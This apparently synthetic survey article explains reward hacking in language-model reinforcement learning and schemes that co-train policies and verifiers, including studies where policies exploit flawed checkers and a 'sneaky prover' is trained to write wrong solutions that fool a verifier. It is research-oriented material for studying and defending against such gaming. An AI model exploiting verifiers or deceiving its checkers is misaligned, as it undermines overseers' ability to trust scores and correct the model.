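# Arms races between policies and verifiers trained against each other

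## Policies, verifiers and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces an answer or an action, and a verifier gives that output a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use this method to turn a language model that only continues text into one that solves mathematics problems, fixes software or answers questions in ways people like.

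Having people carefully read every output would be too expensive, so developers use a cheaper program or model, the verifier, to score outputs. The verifier makes mistakes, and training reinforces the outputs it wrongly rewards along with the good ones. One response is co-training, in which the developer updates the verifier, or an opponent that informs it, in the same process that updates the policy, hoping to close each gap soon after the policy finds it. Biologists call the equivalent process between predators and prey an arms race. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) lists four possible outcomes: one side dies out, one side reaches its optimum and holds the other below its own, both settle at a mutual local optimum, or the race never ends. Some of these outcomes would not leave the developer with a trustworthy verifier.

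### What does the scoring

Language-model training relies on three main kinds of verifier. A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons. People mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns to give a higher score to the answer they would choose. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades an answer according to written instructions, often a rubric of weighted criteria. A test suite runs the policy's program and checks the output; in mathematics, a short script compares the final answer with an answer key instead. In games and simulated worlds, the environment's own checker is the verifier.

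All three main kinds of automatic verifier make mistakes, but in different directions. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of these verifiers in *Checking the Checkers*. Rule-based mathematics checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, mostly because of formatting and notation. Test suites tend to err by accepting wrong solutions. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests although it was known to be wrong. LLM judges also mostly lean towards accepting wrong answers.

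The proxy reward is the score the verifier gives, and the true reward is the score a perfect verifier would give. An exploit is a behaviour that earns high proxy reward without the true reward that the proxy should reflect.

Reward hacking happens when training moves the policy towards exploits, and two definitions of it are in use. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as optimization that leaves the policy with lower true reward than the base policy it started from. A run whose true reward climbs and then loses half of the gain counts as hacking under the first definition but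 not the second. The first definition is more useful for co-training, because the purpose of updating the verifier is to keep the gain.

### The curve against a fixed verifier

RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a familiar pattern that practitioners see when the verifier never changes. The run looks healthy and training reward keeps climbing, but downstream evaluations peak and then decline.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of reward hacking in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels were too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold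 score. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

They expressed the gold score $R$ as a function of $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from where it began. For best-of-$n$ sampling (draw $n$ answers, keep the one with the highest proxy score) and for reinforcement learning, the fitted curves are

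$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate constants for each method. Here $\alpha$ captures the early gain and $\beta$ the damage that builds up later. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-$n$ peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so their curves bent later.

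Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to drift, in which optimization moves the policy's outputs outside the reward model's training data, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. For example, a reward model trained only on cases in which longer answers were better will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They reason that independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy would not make the gold score fall, because selecting hard on the proxy would waste some effort on the noise but still raise the true reward.

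The same pattern appears with LLM judges. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and used a panel of three frontier models as the reference. They measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that the panel unanimously rejected. With the weak judge on medical questions, that share grew from 39% to 65% over training. The policy's score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, the share showed no upward trend but was still 15–21%.

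A panel of models is itself a proxy. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task small enough for a program to compute the true reward exactly. The policy had to explain which features of a request led an access-control rule to allow or block it. One flawed verifier checked whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision but not whether each was needed, so the policy learned to cite unnecessary features. Proxy reward ended at 0.940 while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667, whereas training on the exact reward raised true reward to 0.871. The unnecessary features lowered true reward in all ten replication runs, though the size of the loss varied and was statistically clear in only seven.

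How many exploits the policy produces at the outset matters as well. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write $p$ for the share of outputs the verifier accepts and $q$ for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, correctness is $p(1-q)$, and it falls whenever

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p},$$

that is, whenever the drift towards wrong answers among the accepted ones outweighs the growth in acceptance (dots mark rates of change). In a small simulated problem, correctness rose throughout when $q$ began at 0.1, rose and then fell when it began at 0.3, and fell from the outset at 0.5.

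Not every imperfect verifier is dangerous. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, flipping the reward on 40% of questions at random lowered a model's final mathematics score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular keyword drove accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The keyword did more damage because a policy can learn to produce it, whereas random errors follow no pattern that a policy could learn. Some apparent hacking may also predate the training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites a preregistered comparison of leaky and hardened test suites, which suggests that the base model already wrote the wrong programs found after training. The paper's own experiments found that training can amplify errors that the verifier accepts, and that this effect vanished when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

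A verifier's error rate, measured once before training, is a poor guide to its reliability during training, which depends on whether the current policy can find an error and repeat it. The policy keeps changing, so that reliability can change too. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. This was measured outside reinforcement learning, so the evidence is only suggestive.

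### The co-training loop

A developer could try to get ahead of the problem by collecting far more labels before training starts. The returns are poor. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 1.09. Their bound assumes, however, that somebody picks the pairs to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Co-training drops that assumption and spends its labels on whatever the policy is producing now. The generic loop has five steps:

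1. The policy samples outputs, usually several for each prompt.
2. The verifier scores them.
3. The training algorithm updates the policy. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each score with the average for the same prompt, raising the probability of outputs above it and lowering the rest.
4. People, reference answers or a stronger model label some of the new outputs.
5. The verifier updates on the new labels, and the loop starts again.

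Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, ran a small version of this arms race 500 times. The policy, a language model with 1 billion parameters, wrote eight candidate answers to a prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest. A frozen language model, standing in for human raters, supplied the preference labels used to update the reward model.

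Schemes with this structure can behave very differently depending on what the opponent is rewarded for, where trusted labels enter, and which player updates faster.

The policy's opponent may be the verifier itself or a separate model whose output the verifier uses, such as a critic, a test writer or a second policy that searches for exploits. The opponent may be rewarded for judging accurately, for finding outputs that the verifier misjudges, or for making the policy fail. The choice matters because an opponent rewarded for the policy's failures can succeed by setting impossible tasks, which does not improve the verifier.

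Trusted labels are judgements of correctness made independently of the policy and verifier, such as reference answers or human checks. Moya and colleagues prove that detecting wrongly accepted answers requires some of these labels. If a verifier accepts all correct answers and perhaps some wrong ones, the complete training record, with every prompt, output, score and gradient, is the same whether or not any accepted answers are wrong. A monitor therefore can't detect the errors from that record alone. The proof concerns a fixed verifier, but an opponent that learns only from the verifier's scores has no extra information either. In their language-model test, the verifier checked only the end of each answer, and ordinary training reached 99.4% acceptance but only 2.2% correctness. A correction that used true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers raised correctness to 95.2%.

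The update ratio is how fast or how often one player updates relative to the other. In a simulated experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the policy took 15 gradient steps before each round of reward-model training. A verifier that updates slowly gives the policy time to settle into an exploit, while one that updates very fast may overfit to the policy's latest behavior.

### Terms from game theory

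Game theory can describe two such players. For example, a ticket inspector can check one of two tram lines, red or blue, each morning, and a rider wants to travel without paying. The game is zero-sum if the inspector loses whatever the rider gains. A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. If the inspector always checks the red line, the rider's best response is to take the blue line. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No fixed choice of lines is an equilibrium in this game, because one player would always gain by switching, but it is an equilibrium for each to choose a line by tossing their own coin.

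A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, knowing that the follower will best-respond. A tram company that publishes its inspection odds is a leader. It loses nothing by announcing that it is equally likely to inspect the red line or the blue line, but if it announces that it will always inspect the red line, passengers can ride the blue line for free. Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower. Other researchers reverse the roles, and the choice affects the theory.

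If the company now pays the inspector per ticket checked, and the red line is busier, the game becomes general-sum, because one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. The inspector stays on the red line, the rider stays on the blue line, and the company loses a fare every day. This is also a Nash equilibrium, since neither player has a reason to switch.

Co-training is often general-sum, because the policy maximizes its score while the verifier minimizes its prediction error, and the two can settle into behavior that satisfies both objectives but is useless. *$V_1$* (2026), which trains a solver and a verifier on the same sampled solutions, describes an example. The verifier earns reward for matching the known correctness of each solution. If it trains on pairs of wrong solutions, the solver may drift into writing empty ones, which the verifier then marks as wrong with perfect accuracy.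 *$V_1$* therefore trains the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

Other co-training runs never settle. They cycle, meaning that strategies and counter-strategies recur without lasting progress, as when the inspector follows the rider from red to blue and back again. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), simulated attackers and defenders cycled, with defenders spreading out in response to flanking attacks, and performance oscillated instead of reaching a Nash equilibrium. Forgetting happens when a verifier loses its defence against an exploit the policy has stopped using. *Co-Evolving Complexity* treats cycling as a protection against forgetting, because an opponent may return to any weakness left unguarded, but this can only work if old attacks come back before the defence has faded.

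Disengagement occurs when one side wins so completely that the other gets no useful learning signal. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) shows this in a simulation of evolving hosts and parasites. Once every parasite beat every competing host, all hosts scored zero and all parasites scored one, so selection could no longer favor any host or parasite over the others, and the populations drifted apart. Language-model training can stall for the same reason. When Arunkumar and colleagues used a verifier that checked only the allow-or-block decision, the policy soon got a full score on every attempt and learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

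## Retraining the verifier while the policy trains

In the simplest form of co-training, the developer periodically retrains the verifier to keep it accurate on the policy's current outputs, without using an adversary model to search for exploits. These schemes differ mainly in where the labels for each retraining come from.

### Why early labels go stale

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers from the starting policy, so the drift that Gao and colleagues described makes the reward model less accurate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that collecting more pairs from the starting policy would not solve this problem.

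Let $\pi_1$ be the starting policy and $\pi_i$ a later one, and let $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\theta)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on labelled pairs from policy $\pi$. Suppose $\theta^\circ$ gives the lowest loss on pairs from $\pi_1$, and $\theta^*$ the lowest loss on pairs from $\pi_i$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \geq \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^*),$$

and the two sides are normally equal only before the first update. Extra pairs from $\pi_1$ bring the reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$, which is the best fit for a policy that no longer exists.

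The argument assumes that the reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere. Similarly, if a straight line is fitted to a short stretch of a curve, more points from that stretch would determine the line more precisely but leave it just as wrong further along.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

The direct remedy is to ask people to compare fresh answers from $\pi_i$, but that is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues keep the old comparisons and change how much each one counts:

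$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}\big[\,w \cdot \ell(s, a_w, a_l; \theta)\,\big], \qquad w = \frac{\pi_i(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l \mid s)}{\pi_1(a_w \mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l \mid s)}.$$

Here $s$ is a prompt, $a_w$ the answer the rater preferred, $a_l$ the other answer, and $\ell$ the usual loss for a pair, which is small when the reward model scores $a_w$ well above $a_l$. The weight $w$ measures how much more likely the current policy is than the starting policy to write this pair. If the current policy is twice as likely to write each answer, the pair counts four times as much. The formula needs no new labels, because a rater's preference between two given answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

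In theory, the developer should refit the reward model after every policy update. That would take too many resources, so Ackermann and colleagues refitted it only after every 100,000 training samples. The KL penalty normally keeps the policy near $\pi_1$, but at each refit they reset its reference point to the latest policy, where the new reward model should be accurate.

The main test was summarization, with a gold reward model labelling and scoring the summaries. Ordinary training of a 1-billion-parameter policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, produced summaries that the gold model preferred to the reference summary 62.9% of the time. One refit raised this to 71.4% and a second to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy went from 64.9% to 79.8% in a single run. On a chatbot task, two refits added only about 3 points.

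Refitting more often, after 50,000 or 25,000 samples, gave worse results. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because, in their set-up, each refit also resets the network that PPO uses to predict rewards, and the policy's updates are poor until that network is accurate again. The finding may therefore not apply to algorithms such as GRPO, which have no such network.

Much of the gain came from moving the KL reference point rather than from changing the reward model. In a single-run comparison, PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement. The reward model's training data was also reweighted only slightly. Importance weights can vary wildly, so the researchers flattened them by raising each one to the power 0.001. A pair that the new policy is a million times more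 likely to write then counts only about 1.4% more. The probabilities of whole answers can differ by far more than a factor of a million, so the weights still had some effect.

Reweighting also can't help if the policy discovers an exploit that appears in none of the original pairs, because no weighting of those pairs will teach the reward model that people dislike it. Fresh outputs from the policy would fill the gap, but they need reliable labels. Ackermann and colleagues also tested an earlier method that samples new answers from the policy and gives them synthetic labels. On the same summarization task, it won 57.1% of the time, less often than ordinary PPO, although its three runs varied a lot.

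### Cooper: fresh pairs from a strict checker

In mathematics, developers can easily get reliable labels from a rule-based checker if they use only its acceptances. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of one such checker, Math-Verify, on VerifyBench, a test set of solutions with known correctness. It accepted 360 solutions, of which 345 were correct, a precision of 96%. But it also rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions, so a rejection is much weaker evidence than an acceptance.

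The verifier that Cooper trains is a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, which reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's solution. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a question, and the reward model scores them.
2. Cooper picks at random one solution that Math-Verify accepts. This is the positive example.
3. An assistant language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify does not mark the result as wrong, the assistant tries again. This is the negative example.
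4. GRPO updates the policy on the reward model's scores.
5. The reward model updates to widen the gap between the two examples, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(R_{\text{pos}} - R_{\text{neg}})$, where $R$ is its score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. If steps 2 and 3 gave no valid pair, it skips the question.

The trusted labels thus come from a script that uses reference answers. The positive examples change with the policy, but the negative examples do so only indirectly, if at all, because they are rewrites of correct solutions. The reward model never trains on the wrong solutions that fooled it, so any protection against exploits is indirect.

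Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with a run that used the same reward model but never updated it. Before training, the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, scored 54.63% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With the static reward model, accuracy reached about 58% and then collapsed near step 120, just as the training reward jumped to almost 1.0. Under Cooper, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%. The size of the static run's fall is unclear, because they describe a drop to below 52% but list 29.70% in their results table. Both figures are below the policy's accuracy before training.

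During co-training, the reward model's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed within half a point of 89.7%. The policy still exploited the static copy, which had nearly the same accuracy, 89.42%.

Co-training made the learned reward model usable, but Cooper did barely better than Math-Verify, the script that supplied its labels. Using the script's verdict directly as the reward gave 57.55% on MATH500, half a point below Cooper, and the average gap over five benchmarks was also about half a point for both models tested. A learned verifier would be more useful on tasks that no script can check, but Cooper has no source of positive examples there, a limitation that Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

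### Labels from experts

Written proofs are one such task, since there may be no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier then wrote an analysis of each proof and predicted its score. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ was the predicted score and $s$ was the mathematicians' score.

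The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing a flaw that didn't exist. Experts therefore graded the verifier's analyses as well, and the researchers trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. However, the quality figures came from the meta-verifier itself.

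Shao and colleagues next used the verifier to reward a policy that writes proofs. As the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and experts took longer to label them, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof gets full marks. The remaining proofs are discarded or sent to an expert. This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

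The full-marks rule is the weak point. If every analysis misses the same flaw, the proof enters the verifier's next training set labeled as perfect, and the verifier becomes more likely to miss that flaw. The best evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale comes from experts outside the training loop, who graded the final system's highest-scoring proofs for three competitions. They found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. The sample is small, and the system was searching for correct proofs rather than convincing wrong ones.

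Experts stay involved for longer in *Verifine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The policy takes in driving video, explains what the car should do and plans a path. An LLM judge then scores the explanation against a rubric. A frontier model applies the rubric at first, but it is too slow and expensive to use during reinforcement learning, so the researchers train a model with 2 billion parameters to imitate it.

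Verifine refits the judge only when there are signs that it has become the bottleneck. To detect this, a separate evaluator with human-written references scores the policy on a fixed set of 2,134 scenes. The signs are that this score stops rising, or that it and the judge's reward no longer change by similar amounts. Experts then score some of the newest policy's outputs on which the judge's verdicts look uncertain or inconsistent, and an automated agent revises the rubric until the judge agrees better with the experts. Verifine keeps earlier cases alongside the new ones so that a revision doesn't undo what the judge already does well.

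The first judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on test cases from its own round, but only 0.07 on the harder cases that Zhou and colleagues collected later. After one refit, the correlation on those harder cases was 0.74. This is a direct measurement of a verifier going stale, but the drop is partly so large because the researchers were looking for cases that the judge handled badly.

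The policy's score from the fixed evaluator rose from 60.56 to 67.30, 70.59 and then 71.61 over three rounds. Zhou and colleagues restarted the policy from the same base model in each round, which makes the judges easier to compare. But no policy carried behavior learned under one judge into training under the next, so the experiment can't show whether policy and judge would keep adapting to each other over a long run. The human labels were also not wholly independent of the loop, because experts could revise their scores after reading the agent's explanations, although the test labels stayed frozen.

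### Doing without trusted labels

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, use no outside labels. They start from an existing method called TTRL, in which the model answers a question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. Even when that answer is wrong, many of the rewards can still be right, because most of the other answers may also be wrong and the method gives them no reward. In the run that Pan and colleagues examined, only about 70% of the majority answers were correct, but about 95% of the individual rewards were right at first.

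The reward encourages agreement, so the model's answers become more alike, even on questions where the majority is wrong, and fewer wrong answers fall outside the majority. The share of correct rewards dropped to about 80%. Pan and colleagues call this problem the consensus trap.

CoVerRL has the same model also act as a verifier. After the vote, the model checks solutions that reached the majority answer, and if most of these checks fail, the question drops out of training. The vote also trains the verifier role, which earns reward for accepting solutions with the majority answer and for rejecting one with the rarest answer. With CoVerRL, over 90% of the rewards stayed correct, and the share of correct majority answers rose from 75% to 88%. Some of that rise may come from dropping hard questions rather than from better answers. But the model's first attempts also scored 2.7 to 3.8 points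 higher on average than under TTRL, so the policy itself did improve.

The verifier improved as well. One 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging its own MATH500 solutions rose from 54.0% to 86.5%, but a Llama model's accuracy at judging its answers to graduate-level science questions fell slightly, from 56.9% to 55.2%.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, argue that self-play never removes the work of selecting good data, only moves it to an "anchor" that turns outputs into feedback. CoVerRL's anchor is the vote, which is reliable only while correct answers are more common than any particular wrong one. When the model keeps making the same mistake, CoVerRL trains the verifier to accept it and reject any correct answers. Li and colleagues warn that labels of this kind can become less accurate as the questions get harder.

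*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, which trains its reward model without even a vote. The reward model's input includes the policy's hidden states, the internal activations behind each answer, as well as the text. After each policy update, R2M takes the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest for a prompt and trains it to score the first above the second. This takes little compute because only a small part of the network is updated. Huang and colleagues report a 6.3% gain in win rate on summarization over the same algorithm with an ordinary reward model. If the highest-scoring answer is an exploit, however, the update would train the reward model to score it even higher.

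### What a verifier's own feedback can't do

The schemes without trusted labels depend on the model's existing knowledge being mostly right. Moya and colleagues studied what is possible without that assumption, and their proofs cover more than detection.

Even a developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't tell from the training record which ones they are. No adjustment to training that uses only this record is guaranteed to make wrongly accepted answers rarer without also making correct ones rarer. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers to a question, A and B, and only one is correct. The training record is the same whichever one it is, so any method that relies only on the record has the same effect in both cases. If it makes B rarer, it helps when B is wrong and does harm when B is correct. The same limit applies to regularization, because a KL penalty uses only the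 policy and the verifier.

The proofs assume a fixed verifier, but their reasoning seems to apply to CoVerRL and R2M too. The record in the proofs includes the policy's outputs and parameters, which are enough to compute the votes and the hidden states. Neither scheme can therefore offer a guarantee, though both can still work when the majority or the current reward model is usually right.

Moya and colleagues also derive when the problem grows. Let $\bar{s}_G$, $\bar{s}_H$ and $\bar{s}_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers, that is, the directions in which to move the policy's parameters to make each group more likely. The share $q$ of accepted answers that are wrong rises exactly when

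$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)^\top(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive when the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so exploits shape the policy's next update more when the policy already produces more of them. This is a reason to correct a verifier before an exploit has spread.

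An audit, in which someone checks whether an accepted answer is correct, supplies the missing information. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the policy's update without changing the verifier. They compute the update direction that makes the audited wrong answers less likely, then remove any part of it that would slow the growth in acceptance. The policy's reward keeps rising at the same rate, so any probability the correction takes from wrong answers goes to correct ones. In a small simulation without the removal step, the correction at first made both correct and wrong answers rarer.

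In the researchers' language-model test, auditing every accepted answer instead of a quarter of them raised correctness by only 2 percentage points, to 97.2%. But the task was easy to audit because they had planted only one exploit, copying a misleading hint from the prompt, which a modest number of labels can identify.

Their theorem also bounds the share of wrong answers over time:

$$q(t) \leq e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\big(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\big),$$

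where $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction, $\kappa$ measures how much the correction can achieve for a given strength, and $D$ is an upper limit on the pressure towards wrong answers. The initial share dies away, and the share that remains is smaller when the correction is stronger. The bound requires the audits to cover every wrongly accepted answer that the policy produces during the run, so it no longer applies once the policy moves to an exploit that nobody has audited.

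## Training an exploit-seeking policy to harden the verifier

If a developer retrains a verifier only on the policy's ordinary outputs, the training data will not include an exploit until the policy has started to use it. The developer can look for exploits earlier by training a second policy, rewarding it for outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts. The developer then trains the verifier to reject those outputs.

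A high score alone doesn't show that an output exploits the verifier, because good outputs earn high scores too. The developer needs separate evidence that the output is bad, which is easiest to get when the task has an answer key.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI on grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). When they trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions grew long and became almost unreadable. They therefore trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller verifier could check, hoping that people would also find them easier to check.

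The prover is a single language model that plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The helpful prover is the policy that the developer wants to keep, and the sneaky prover is its opponent's teacher: it supplies the verifier with hard examples. Each round has three steps:

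1. The verifier trains on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, and learns to score the correct one higher.
2. The verifier stays fixed while the prover trains against it with PPO, in a randomly chosen role for each problem.
3. Solutions from the new prover join the verifier's training data for the next round.

Kirchner and colleagues split the problems in half between the prover and the verifier, so the verifier never trains on a problem that the prover has trained on. Both models restart from their initial weights each round. Only the verifier's training data changes between rounds. It mixes solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions.

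The mixture protects against forgetting. The reset, like the restarts in Verifine, makes the rounds easy to compare, but it means the experiment measures how long a new attacker needs rather than how the two players would adapt to each other over a long run.

The researchers tried three rewards for the prover. Let $V$ be the verifier's score for a solution, and $V'$ the same score minus the average for that problem and role. A solution fits the role if it is correct and the role is helpful, or wrong and the role is sneaky. The first reward, signed relative convincingness (SRC), is

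$$R_{\text{SRC}} = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \leq 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the sneaky prover writes a solution that scores 0.4 above average. The prover earns 0.4 if the solution is wrong and loses 0.4 if it is correct. If the solution scores below average, the prover loses 1 whether or not the solution is correct, so training pushes the prover first to convince the verifier.

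The second reward, correctness-gated convincingness (CGC), reverses that priority. It equals $V$ if the solution fits the role and $-2$ otherwise. The third reward is $V$ alone, and the prover has no roles. The researchers call this scheme "iterative goodharting", after the adage that a measure stops being useful once people optimize it.

### How the verifier held up

Under the SRC reward, the sneaky prover needed more training steps in each successive round to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. This could have been a side effect of the shared weights, since training in the helpful role might hold back the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers with only the sneaky role, using each of the three rewards. These attackers also took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds.

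Larger verifiers, as measured by pretraining compute, were harder to exploit. No attacker found an exploit against verifiers one hundredth the size of the prover within 8,000 steps after the initial round. Verifiers one thousandth the size of the prover remained vulnerable to two of the three attackers until round 4.

These tests go somewhat beyond the attacks used in training, because the verifier had learned only from provers trained with the SRC reward. But every attacker was the same kind of model, trained in the same general way. Kirchner and colleagues say a fuller test would add standard attacks from other research, including ones that use the verifier's parameters.

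Training also worked poorly when the verifier was far smaller than the prover or the same size. With a verifier one ten-thousandth the size of the prover, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that the smallest verifiers couldn't do the task at all, and that a prover of equal size can predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. But they had tuned the training settings for only one verifier size, so poor settings may explain some of these failures.

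The CGC reward gave less reliable progress. The number of steps to a successful attack fell between rounds 1 and 3 and did not start to rise until round 5, probably because the two roles quickly developed different writing styles. Most helpful solutions were correct and most sneaky ones were wrong, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of the mistakes.

To check this explanation, the researchers trained a very small classifier to predict which role had written a solution. The classifier could distinguish the roles throughout training under the CGC reward. Under the SRC reward, it could do so easily in the first round but was close to chance in the last. An exploit-seeking policy therefore needs to produce bad outputs that resemble good ones, or the verifier can score well in training without learning what the developer wants.

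Iterative goodharting had mixed results. In each round, the prover trained on the verifier's score until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, and the researchers then added solutions from the whole run to the verifier's training data. Later provers generally took longer to reach that point, although one verifier size became somewhat easier to exploit partway through. When the researchers attacked these verifiers with the SRC and CGC rewards, which had not been used in their training, robustness improved in some cases but not in others.

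### The price in accuracy and labels

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds but stayed less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". Some of it may come from having one model play both roles, since the helpful prover's accuracy dipped at the end of each round as the model learned the sneaky role. They also suggest reducing the gap by letting one model reason in whatever form works best and having a second rewrite the result for the reader.

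In return, people could check the solutions. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged the final helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the initial model, which solved fewer problems. Their accuracy fell on solutions from the model trained only for correctness. A pilot study suggested that people also found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge, although the researchers warn that the study's design was flawed.

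The procedure depends on trusted labels. A program compares every final answer with a known one, and the result determines both the prover's reward and the verifier's training target. Without this comparison, the sneaky prover could not earn reward for wrong answers. The experiment also used only one fairly easy set of problems, on which a wrong solution nearly always ends in a wrong number.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses worked solutions to get more detailed labels. The verifier is a process reward model, which judges each step of a solution. An opposing generator takes a correct step from a reference solution and rewrites it. Its reward is 1 if the new step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the verifier catches the error, and $-1$ if the new step is still correct.

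A program compares the new step's wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference to decide whether the step is wrong. This means people don't need to label individual steps, but the program could mistake an unusual correct step for an error. Half of the verifier's training data is reference steps, and the other half is rewritten steps from current and past generators.

The researchers tested the verifier by using it to choose between candidate steps in other models' solutions. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best competing process reward model. An unweighted average of the five mathematics benchmarks they list gives a smaller gain, between 1.8 and 2.9 points across four solver models. The verifier did no better than that competitor on the benchmark closest to its training data, so the gain came from less familiar problems.

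That is encouraging evidence of generalization, but the test used ordinary mistakes rather than errors produced by a new attacker. Both players had 8 billion parameters, and in OpenAI's experiment a verifier the same size as its opponent had failed to become more robust. Solver accuracy isn't enough to tell whether this verifier became more robust. Juneja and colleagues also prove that a regularized version of their game converges to an equilibrium, but say they do not claim to have found one in practice.

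### Using a second reward model as the witness

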